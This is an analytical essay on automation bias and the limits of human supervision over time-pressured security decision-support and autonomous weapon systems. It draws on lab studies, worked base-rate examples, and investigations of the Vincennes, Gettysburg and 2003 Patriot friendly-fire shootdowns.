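# Human Operators and AI in Time-Pressured Security Decisions: Automation Bias and the Practical Limits of Autonomy

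## How people and machines share a decision under time pressure

Soldiers, intelligence analysts, police officers, baggage screeners and network defenders often have only seconds or minutes to decide whether something is a threat, and software increasingly advises them. A radar console may label an approaching aircraft hostile, or a scanner may draw a box around a shape in a suitcase. These are decision-support systems, which rank, classify or recommend, and leave a person to accept or reject the result. The operator is anyone who receives the output and acts on it.

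Operators show automation bias when they rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. They show algorithm aversion when they reject machine advice that is right, or more reliable than the alternative. Their reliance is calibrated when they follow advice about as often as its accuracy justifies. Time pressure makes calibration harder because operators may not have time to check doubtful advice.

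One response to time pressure is to let a machine carry out some functions, such as selecting or engaging a target, without further human input. This is called autonomy, and it describes individual functions rather than whole weapons. For example, a guided missile may steer itself all the way to a target that a person chose.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves, whereas with a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. The difference matters when the operator does nothing, whether because of distraction, doubt or lack of time. A real missile may then go unanswered if the system needs approval, while a mistaken engagement will go ahead if it doesn't.

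The right to stop the machine is also useful only if there is enough time to use it. If the machine fires four seconds after it signals a target, and a person needs ten seconds to notice, understand and intervene, the supervision is nominal because the person cannot stop the machine in time.

According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, American targeting doctrine revised in April says that humans currently initiate actions and envisions systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so the response does not contradict what the doctrine envisions for the future.

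Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the governing American policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it doesn't set a single level for every weapon and situation. Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive contains no general requirement for a human in the loop.

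The 2023 version of the policy was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it in March 2026. President Trump then signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the signing to 5 June, so the deadline fell in early September, and a newer text may already have replaced the 2023 wording. A Senate defence bill also uses the policy's central phrase. It would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not detail what that judgment would look like. Tan's (2026) *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a lack of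 agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the 2023 directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. The directive also exempts cyber capabilities. Decision-support software is left out on the presumption that such software preserves human judgment because a person still makes the decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider that presumption flawed.

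### Formal approval and informed decision

Their worked example shows why one might doubt this. Analysts ask a system to find and rank targets. It combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a list with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already nearby. The system returns a plan with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the risk to civilians.

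People choose at every step of this story, but the same software produced the list, the ranking and the estimate of harm, and nobody has looked at the satellite image. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that a human formally authorises the force after the system has already shaped how the decision is framed.

An operator can formally approve a machine's recommendation by pressing a button or giving an order over the radio. To make an informed decision, the operator also needs evidence independent of the machine's conclusion and enough time to use it. A rough test is whether the operator would have been less likely to approve the recommendation if it had been wrong. If not, the approval may settle who is responsible, but it does not filter out errors.

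What counts as independent evidence depends on the type of operation. Air defence crews can use identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends an aircraft a radio query and checks for a coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment may be off or broken and civilian airliners do not carry the military codes. Before anyone approves a target for an air strike, staff may check the intelligence behind it, a step called target vetting. Vetting helps less than it seems to if the staff consult the same database the software used to make its recommendation.

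In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) makes a serious case against simply demanding more human involvement. She argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can add to the load on someone already under stress. Her best example is the catapult launch from an American aircraft carrier. The Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during launch, because the flight computer sets the angle for a safe departure and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot still watches the launch closely and remains responsible for it.

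This example settles the question for catapult launches, but it is less clear how far it applies to other decisions. Launches are much alike, and the Navy finds out at once whether each has succeeded. Decisions about unidentified aircraft in a war zone have neither advantage, and the aircraft may belong to someone trying to deceive the radar. The case for not intervening is as strong as the evidence that the machine is reliable under the conditions in which people will use it.

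### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

A decision made on a machine's advice can end in four ways.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Advice is right** | Correct result | Valid result lost |
| **Advice is wrong** | Commission error | Machine's error caught |

A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, such as firing on a friendly aircraft because a console labeled it hostile. An attack on one's own or allied forces is called friendly fire, and military reports also call it fratricide.

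Omission errors are not in the table because they involve no advice. The operator fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The remedies also differ. An operator who distrusts an alarm can check what triggered it, but without an alarm, the operator has no indication of where to look. The distinction is somewhat less clear in on-the-loop supervision, where an operator can follow wrong advice by doing nothing. If the machine has displayed its wrong choice and the operator lets it proceed, the mistake is better described as a commission error.

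Placing a case in the table requires evidence, independent of the machine and the operator, of what the object or person actually was. Wreckage on the ground can provide it. Such evidence may be very hard to get after a strike on a building full of people. When an operator rejects the machine's advice, it is often never available because nobody checks afterward, as with a suitcase that went through unopened.

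A single commission error does not prove automation bias. An operator who follows a machine that is right 99 times in 100 will eventually act on a wrong recommendation, and may still have been right to rely on the machine. Showing bias requires further evidence, such as that the operator ignored contrary information they had, or repeatedly accepted recommendations when the machine's record did not justify doing so.

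### The laboratory origin of automation bias

The idea of automation bias came out of research on aircraft cockpits. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka proposed that people use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing other information.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested automation bias on students in a simple flight simulation. The students kept a marker on target while watching gauges for events that called for a response. Some had only the gauges. Others also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. The students knew that the gauges were always correct.

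When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, students who had both the aid and the gauges missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

These effects are large, but they apply only to events on which the experimenters made the aid fail. They don't show whether an aid that rarely fails is worth having overall. The participants were also students with little at stake.

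Professional experience does not seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots in a simulator a false automated warning of an engine fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would not do so on such an alert alone. People's accounts of how they would respond to a machine's advice are therefore poor evidence of how they will respond. Researchers have since run experiments with military personnel to test whether soldiers behave like students and airline pilots.

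### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Better machines make fewer errors, but they also make the remaining errors harder for a person to catch. *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of earlier experiments, reports that consistently accurate automation produces more commission errors than automation whose accuracy varies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had similarly found that people monitoring an automated system caught far fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. This effect appeared when people had other tasks to do at the same time, as operations room staff normally do.

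Operators stop checking a machine's recommendations carefully partly because most checks find no error. Suppose that a machine errs once in 1,000 recommendations and that a proper check takes two minutes. A diligent operator will then spend about 33 hours checking, on average, for each error found. The operator's attention will probably drift, and an operator with other urgent work may be right to spend the two minutes on that instead.

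Operators also learn little about rare failures from experience. After 300 correct recommendations in a row, an operator can rule out only error rates above about 1% (at the conventional 95% confidence level), so the machine could still fail once in 150 times or once in 15,000. Those 300 successes also came on ordinary days, and the machine may fail precisely when an adversary or an unusual traffic pattern gives it data unlike anything it has handled before.

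Once operators see the machine fail, their trust in it tends to drop sharply and recover slowly. The same operator can therefore go from relying on the machine too much to relying on it too little, even if its average accuracy stays the same.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier experiments and found that when an automated aid was less than roughly 70% reliable, people did better with no aid at all. Other researchers have found that less reliable aids can still help people who also see the raw data and can combine it with the aid's output. This is another reason it matters whether the operator has the radar return or only the label.

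### Three illustrations with invented numbers

**Rare threats.** Suppose that a radar system follows 10,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. It detects 99% of the hostile ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. The expected numbers of alerts are:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alerts: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

The operator receives about 110 alerts, of which about 100 are false. Any given alert therefore has only a 9% chance of being right, even though many people would call this machine 99% accurate. An operator who fires on every alert will nearly always hit the wrong thing, while one who learns to ignore them will be right nearly every time but will miss the ten real threats.

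How often an alert is right depends on how common threats are, as well as on the machine's quality. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tracks were hostile, the same equipment would give 990 true alerts and 90 false ones, so an alert would be right about 92% of the time. Habits that work in wartime may therefore be disastrous in a tense peace, and vice versa.

A second check can make alerts more reliable when threats are rare. If it has the same error rates as the radar system and fails independently of it, about 10 true alerts and 1 false one will pass both. The independence is essential because a second check that uses the same faulty track will repeat the mistake, and the operator will take the repetition for confirmation.

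Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 recommendations from a system, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The operator accepts 80% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. The operator therefore catches 20 errors, lets 80 through, and rejects 90 correct recommendations.

This operator accepts 890 of 1,000 recommendations, which almost exactly matches the machine's 90% accuracy. The operator's reliance is calibrated by the earlier definition, but the operator can barely tell good advice from bad. Rejecting 110 recommendations at random would have caught 11 errors on average, and the operator's choices only reduce the share of errors among accepted recommendations from 10% to about 9%. The overall acceptance rate, often the only figure an organisation could easily publish, does not show how poorly the operator separates good advice from bad.

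If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the review made things worse, because the machine alone would have made 100 mistakes and the machine with its reviewer made 170. Catching 20 errors while losing 90 valid results is worthwhile only if an error that gets through does more than four and a half times as much harm as a lost valid result. Most people would put the ratio far higher than that for a lethal strike on the wrong house. The balance is quite different in baggage screening, where the machine's error is a false alarm that leads a screener to open a suitcase needlessly, while a lost valid result may be a missed bomb.

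If an operator spends 20 seconds reviewing each recommendation before deciding, 1,000 recommendations a day take a little under 6 person-hours, which one person can complete in a shift. At 30 minutes each, they take 500 person-hours and require 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

An organisation that installs such a system to save labour is unlikely to hire the 63 reviewers needed to give each of 1,000 daily recommendations half an hour. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day could give every recommendation just under five minutes, or give about 150 of them the full half hour and the other 850 about 20 seconds each. The second plan is better if somebody can tell in advance which 150 deserve the attention. The easiest way to choose them is by the machine's own confidence score, but then the mistakes with the highest scores get only 20 seconds of review.

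## Two American cruisers that fired on the wrong aircraft, 1988 and 2024

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F fighter over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. Both crews believed they were defending their ships against an attack.

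Both ships carried versions of the same combat system, Aegis, which connects a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. The radar follows many aircraft at once, and the computers give each one a track number and store its position, course, speed and altitude under that number. Operators sit at consoles in the combat information center and select a track to see its data. In 1988 the captain and his senior officers also watched four large screens, which showed where each aircraft was and any label the crew had attached to it. Those screens could not show altitude in real time, so somebody had to read it off a small console display more than once to learn whether an aircraft was climbing or diving, and then tell the captain.

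### The seven minutes of Flight 655

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had crew testimony and the ship's data tapes, from which engineers reconstructed the radar picture and most of the operators' button presses.

Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off desks. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late and flew towards the ship.

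| Time (Zulu) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14; another puts "F-14" on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Vincennes tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
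| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Radio warnings continue; the captain holds fire at 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute the captain starts to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

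The airliner climbed throughout its flight. Captain Will Rogers learned that it might be a threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

The mistaken identification began with an IFF reply. Military aircraft answer IFF queries in Mode II, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. Flight 655 answered in Mode III, code 6760, from takeoff until the missile hit. But the operator responsible for identification saw a Mode II reply, code 1100, on a separate IFF display, and the ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14s.

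Fogarty's team thought the stray reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The operator had selected the airliner when it was over the runway and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the zone from which his display accepted replies stayed at the airfield until he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far along the surface, which would have let the parked aircraft answer the query, and the operator would have attributed its reply to the airliner. The investigators never identified the aircraft, so this remains a plausible reconstruction. Another sailor, the tactical information coordinator, queried the airliner again after the report and got only Mode III, but the F-14 label stayed on the screen.

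One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, two sailors judged that it was a regular airline flight. They recalled telling the officer in charge of the watch, who didn't remember hearing it. The captain of Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat to his ship, but his decision was easier because his ship was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

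### Scenario fulfillment and the reported dive

Rogers received correct altitude reports until the airliner was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began announcing, and by the end shouting, that it was descending, although his console showed it climbing.

Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. The report drew on their advice and used the term "scenario fulfillment" for what may have happened, which is when a person already convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. On this account, the coordinator perceived a dive because he believed that an F-14 was attacking and that an attacking F-14 would dive.

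The report also suggests that he may have read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two himself. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the report that the coordinator described a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. That fits this explanation well, because ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles, heard as thousands of feet, would match exactly that rate. Neither explanation accounts for everything, since several other operators also remembered a descent. One of them recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

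Rogers had an adviser, the senior air defence coordinator, whose job was to catch such errors. The adviser's console would have shown the climb at a glance, but he passed the report of a dive to Rogers without checking it. He later testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the people who made it. Rogers had moved him to that seat because he was the best air defence officer on board. This left the ship's ordinary air defence post to a less experienced officer, who kept pressing the wrong button when his console prompted him to select a weapon. Meanwhile, another operator asked more than 20 times for permission to illuminate the target. Crist concluded that the change of seats had removed a second check on the information.

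A reused track number may have added to the confusion. Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, while Sides reported it as 4131. The computers merged the two tracks under 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Some later accounts say that Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, and that somebody looked up that number and read him the strike aircraft's figures.

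The timeline gives this theory a little support. An operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds about a minute and a half before the decision to fire. The aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, although its highest speed in the timeline is 385. But the log does not show that anybody passed the figure on, and the investigators' opinions on the engagement do not name the reused number as a cause. The investigators found that no two aircraft had shared the airliner's number during the engagement, but somebody could still have asked for a number that was no longer the airliner's.

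### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

Writers sometimes cite the case as an example of people rejecting a machine that was right. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses it to illustrate the harm that algorithm aversion can do. According to the paper, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

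The investigation does not support this. Aegis did not recommend treating Flight 655 as civilian, so the crew had no such recommendation to reject. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft, and that this remained "a matter for human judgment". The system held two labels for the flight in those seven minutes, both wrong and both entered by people. An operator entered "unknown assumed enemy" under a standing order that applied to every track coming out of Iran, and the crew then entered "F-14".

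Aegis correctly recorded a climbing aircraft that answered only in Mode III, and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on that data alone. But the data would not have proved that the aircraft was harmless, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed airline routes.

Vincennes is mainly a case of bad information that people created and passed on by voice. The crew also relied somewhat too heavily on a machine, basing its identification on one momentary IFF reply that a second query failed to reproduce. It underused the altitude data, but this was different from algorithm aversion, so training the crew to trust its machine's recommendations would not have helped Rogers, who needed somebody to show him the altitude.

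The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report of a dive mattered. Crowe thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. Crist thought it may have been pivotal. The sequence of events partly supports both views. Rogers had asked for permission to fire at 20 miles before he heard about any descent, so the identification as an F-14 and the unanswered radio calls had already brought him close to firing. But he then let the aircraft pass 20 miles without firing, partly because his ship had detected no fighter radar, and he fired soon after the reports of a dive began. The tapes can't resolve the disagreement, because the system did not save what Rogers and his adviser called up on their own displays.

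The tapes did correct the first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had at first announced that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor, at more than 500 miles per hour. Vincennes had reported much the same to headquarters after the engagement, including a descent and a speed of 445 knots (about 512 miles per hour). Without the recordings, the crew's mistaken memories might have remained the official version.

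### Displays for people under stress

Both endorsers asked for research. Crowe wanted displays that separated crucial information from the rest, and suggested showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crist wanted the Navy to measure how stress affects crews on complex ships. In 1990 the Navy began a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which studied displays and team training.

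The display researchers first tested experienced officers on existing equipment in simulated crises close to shore, and found that they sometimes lost track of the situation. They then built a prototype to run beside the usual displays. For a selected aircraft, one part plotted the recent flight history, so that an officer could see a climb without remembering earlier readings. Another part listed the evidence for and against the view that the aircraft was a threat. This was meant to counter scenario fulfillment by keeping conflicting evidence on the screen after the crew had made up its mind.

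Morrison, Kelly, Moore and Hutchins (1998), in *Implications of Decision-Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, tested the prototype on eight teams of expert Navy officers. The teams worked through simulated scenarios using their usual displays, either with or without the prototype. With it, they talked significantly less to clarify what was going on, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive action against imminent threats.

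These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and nobody in the simulator was in danger. None of the three measures counts how often a team fired on a harmless aircraft, which was the error on Vincennes. Faster defensive action would be a disadvantage if it came with more such errors, though the early identification of contacts suggests that the officers understood the situation better. Such a display can also use only the evidence that reaches it, and on Gettysburg some of the most important evidence did not arrive.

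### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

Gettysburg was the air defence commander for the strike group of the carrier Harry S. Truman, which was fighting the Houthis, the Iranian-backed force that controls much of Yemen. Gettysburg had far better equipment than Vincennes. Soon after the shootdown, TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* described the event as all the more puzzling because the ship had a more advanced Aegis system and could combine data from many sensors.

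The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025. Two identification systems had been failing for weeks: IFF and Link 16, a radio network over which friendly aircraft broadcast their position and identity. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, crew members described intermittent faults in which old IFF replies stayed on the screen, military Mode 5 replies failed to appear, or replies did not match up with the network through which the ships share radar data.

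Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the fullest timeline of the night. During planning, the air defence briefing went out without full approval and did not reach every unit. The carrier launched its strikes on Yemen at around 5 p.m. Link 16 went down on Gettysburg from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. The change surprised Gettysburg's commander, Captain Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice his concern.

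As the jets returned to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged. People on Gettysburg came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed, but two were still in the air and appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". A helicopter landing on board had limited the ship's own radar coverage until shortly before the engagement, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

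At 11:25 p.m. Zulu, early on 22 December local time, Gettysburg fired at a refuelling jet that was coming in to land, which the ship's crew had mistaken for an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two crew members saw the launch and assumed that the target was a drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them. About a minute later the ship fired at a second jet. Its pilot accelerated, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

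The strike group's command first noticed signs of trouble at 11:25 as well. The group's military lawyer saw symbols for friendly aircraft where the supposed missile was, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Aviationist's *Let's Examine the Pilots' Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024) reported an earlier account in which the carrier's captain, once told what had happened, immediately ordered all ships to abort their missiles. Both accounts may be right, since they concern different officers. Either way, the second shot came so soon after the first that only an order within about a minute could have prevented it.

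### What the crew of Gettysburg relied on

Hodges's crew did not know that the missing "friendly" signals were weak evidence of a threat. Several people on board had noticed that IFF failed often, but those on duty at the time did not know it was not working, according to TWZ. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were functioning.

Suppose, for illustration, that before any IFF query an aircraft near the carrier is nine times as likely to be friendly as hostile, and that hostile aircraft never give a valid reply. If working equipment misses 2% of friendly replies, an aircraft is about 85% likely to be hostile when no reply registers. If faulty equipment misses half of them, the aircraft is about 82% likely to be friendly. An operator who sees no reply can't tell which case applies without knowing whether the equipment is working. The same ambiguity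 was important in one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology and for failing to notice warning signs or voice concerns. This is automation bias combined with bad information. The crew treated the absence of a "friendly" signal as a report that the aircraft was hostile, which is neither a standard commission error nor a standard omission error.

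Limited joint training helps to explain why people did not fill the gap. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and its crew took no part in planning that day's strikes. One strike group official complained that the ships had practiced together at sea for just two days, which left no time to retry what did not work. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes a lack of integrated training and of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates stepping in when they see a superior making a mistake.

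The published accounts do not record anyone on Gettysburg challenging the shot before the ship fired. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored, but not who made them or exactly when. Hodges's objection earlier that evening was to switching jets to defence. Somebody in the room may have had doubts and kept quiet, or spoken up and been mentioned only in the redacted pages.

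These accounts of the 2024 incident do not list fatigue as a cause, though it would be plausible in a night battle after weeks of deployment. Breaking Defense mentions sleep deprivation, but only in connection with two destroyer collisions in 2017. Crist called fatigue and stress the most reasonable explanation for the false altitude reports on Vincennes in 1988.

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, while the 2025 Gettysburg investigation found that Hodges's decision was not prudent and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The verdicts differed partly because the standards did. Fogarty judged Rogers on the information that was available to him and that he used, including the false reports. The Gettysburg investigation judged Hodges on the "totality of information available" to him. Under that stricter standard, the correct altitude on the Vincennes consoles would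 count heavily against Rogers. Hodges might have been judged less harshly under Fogarty's standard, since his crew was unable to correct his understanding of events.

Hindsight is a larger problem for Gettysburg because the public can't see what Hodges saw. It is hard to know which of the clues that are easy to list afterwards, all suggesting the jets were friendly, were visible on his displays just before he fired, among the tracks of real drones and missiles. It is also unclear from the published accounts how a returning jet that appeared as "unknown" came to be identified as a cruise missile. If the software proposed that identity, the crew followed its wrong advice. If an operator entered it, Gettysburg more closely resembles Vincennes, in that others took a human guess on the screen for the system's own finding.

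## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado bomber returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March, and the second was a US Navy F/A-18 fighter near Karbala on 2 April. In both cases the software itself reported an enemy missile, so these shootdowns are better evidence than Vincennes or Gettysburg of how people respond to wrong machine advice.

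### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van in which two operators run the engagement. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the software classifies it by its flight path and other features, including whether it answers an IFF query. The classes include aircraft, tactical ballistic missiles (short-range rockets that fly in a high arc) and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery. The operators are supposed to add information the software lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, and then apply the rules on when they may fire.

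Patriot's operating mode determines what happens if the operators do nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the system holds fire until an operator authorises the engagement, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the engagement.

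Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting missiles in a nuclear war. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space, when almost any risk of error was tolerable. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. According to Hawley, the apparent success of 1991 made the Army complacent, and it then reduced its crews' experience level and training.

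By 2003, Patriot crews normally used automatic mode against ballistic missiles. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching to this mode as trading control to the computer.

### The Tornado

A Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, just after it began its descent to Ali Al Salem air base, and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

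The British board found weaknesses in nearly every safeguard. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground staff had tested it successfully before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The battery could query in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they can only have mattered if the fault left Mode 1 working, because a transponder without power cannot answer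 in any mode.

The battery also lacked a wider view of the air traffic around it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The planners who set the return route for friendly aircraft had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. That engagement gave their trust in the system some basis, though it involved a different class of target.

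The British board says the crew had about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users, says they had less than 10 seconds. The figures may count from different moments, such as when the track appeared and when it met the last criterion for attack, but neither source explains its figure. In a minute, the crew might have had time to ask the neighbouring battery about the track, but in ten seconds they could have done little more than accept or refuse what the screen showed.

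The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile. American investigators took a narrower view of the cause. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, blamed the failed IFF for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed existing procedures.

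### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

On 24 March local time, the day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery south of Najaf for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile at it. AP reported at the time, citing CENTCOM, that the battery's radar had locked on to the jet and that the missile damaged the radar but injured no Americans.

Friendly pilots had reason to be nervous about the Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the airpower analyst Benjamin Lambeth as writing that when a Patriot radar locked on to them, some aircrews had to manoeuvre hard, drop chaff (strips that confuse radar) and call the radar planes overhead to get the lock broken. The F-16 pilot made much the same mistake as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, treating a radar signal as evidence of an enemy without a reliable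 way to rule out a friend.

What the battery's crew saw is uncertain. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims, without giving a source, that they had taken cover from mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If this is true, nobody was supervising the battery while a friendly jet was within its radar's view.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This put a human back in the loop, since readying a launcher now served as approval to fire.

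On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley's 2017 account attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at the battalion headquarters, who was in charge of the engagement, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the rush. Hawley gives no figure for how long the director had.

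The missile was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot interceptor that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own radar seeker for the final approach. Hawley believes the seeker found no ballistic missile where it searched and homed in on the nearby F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

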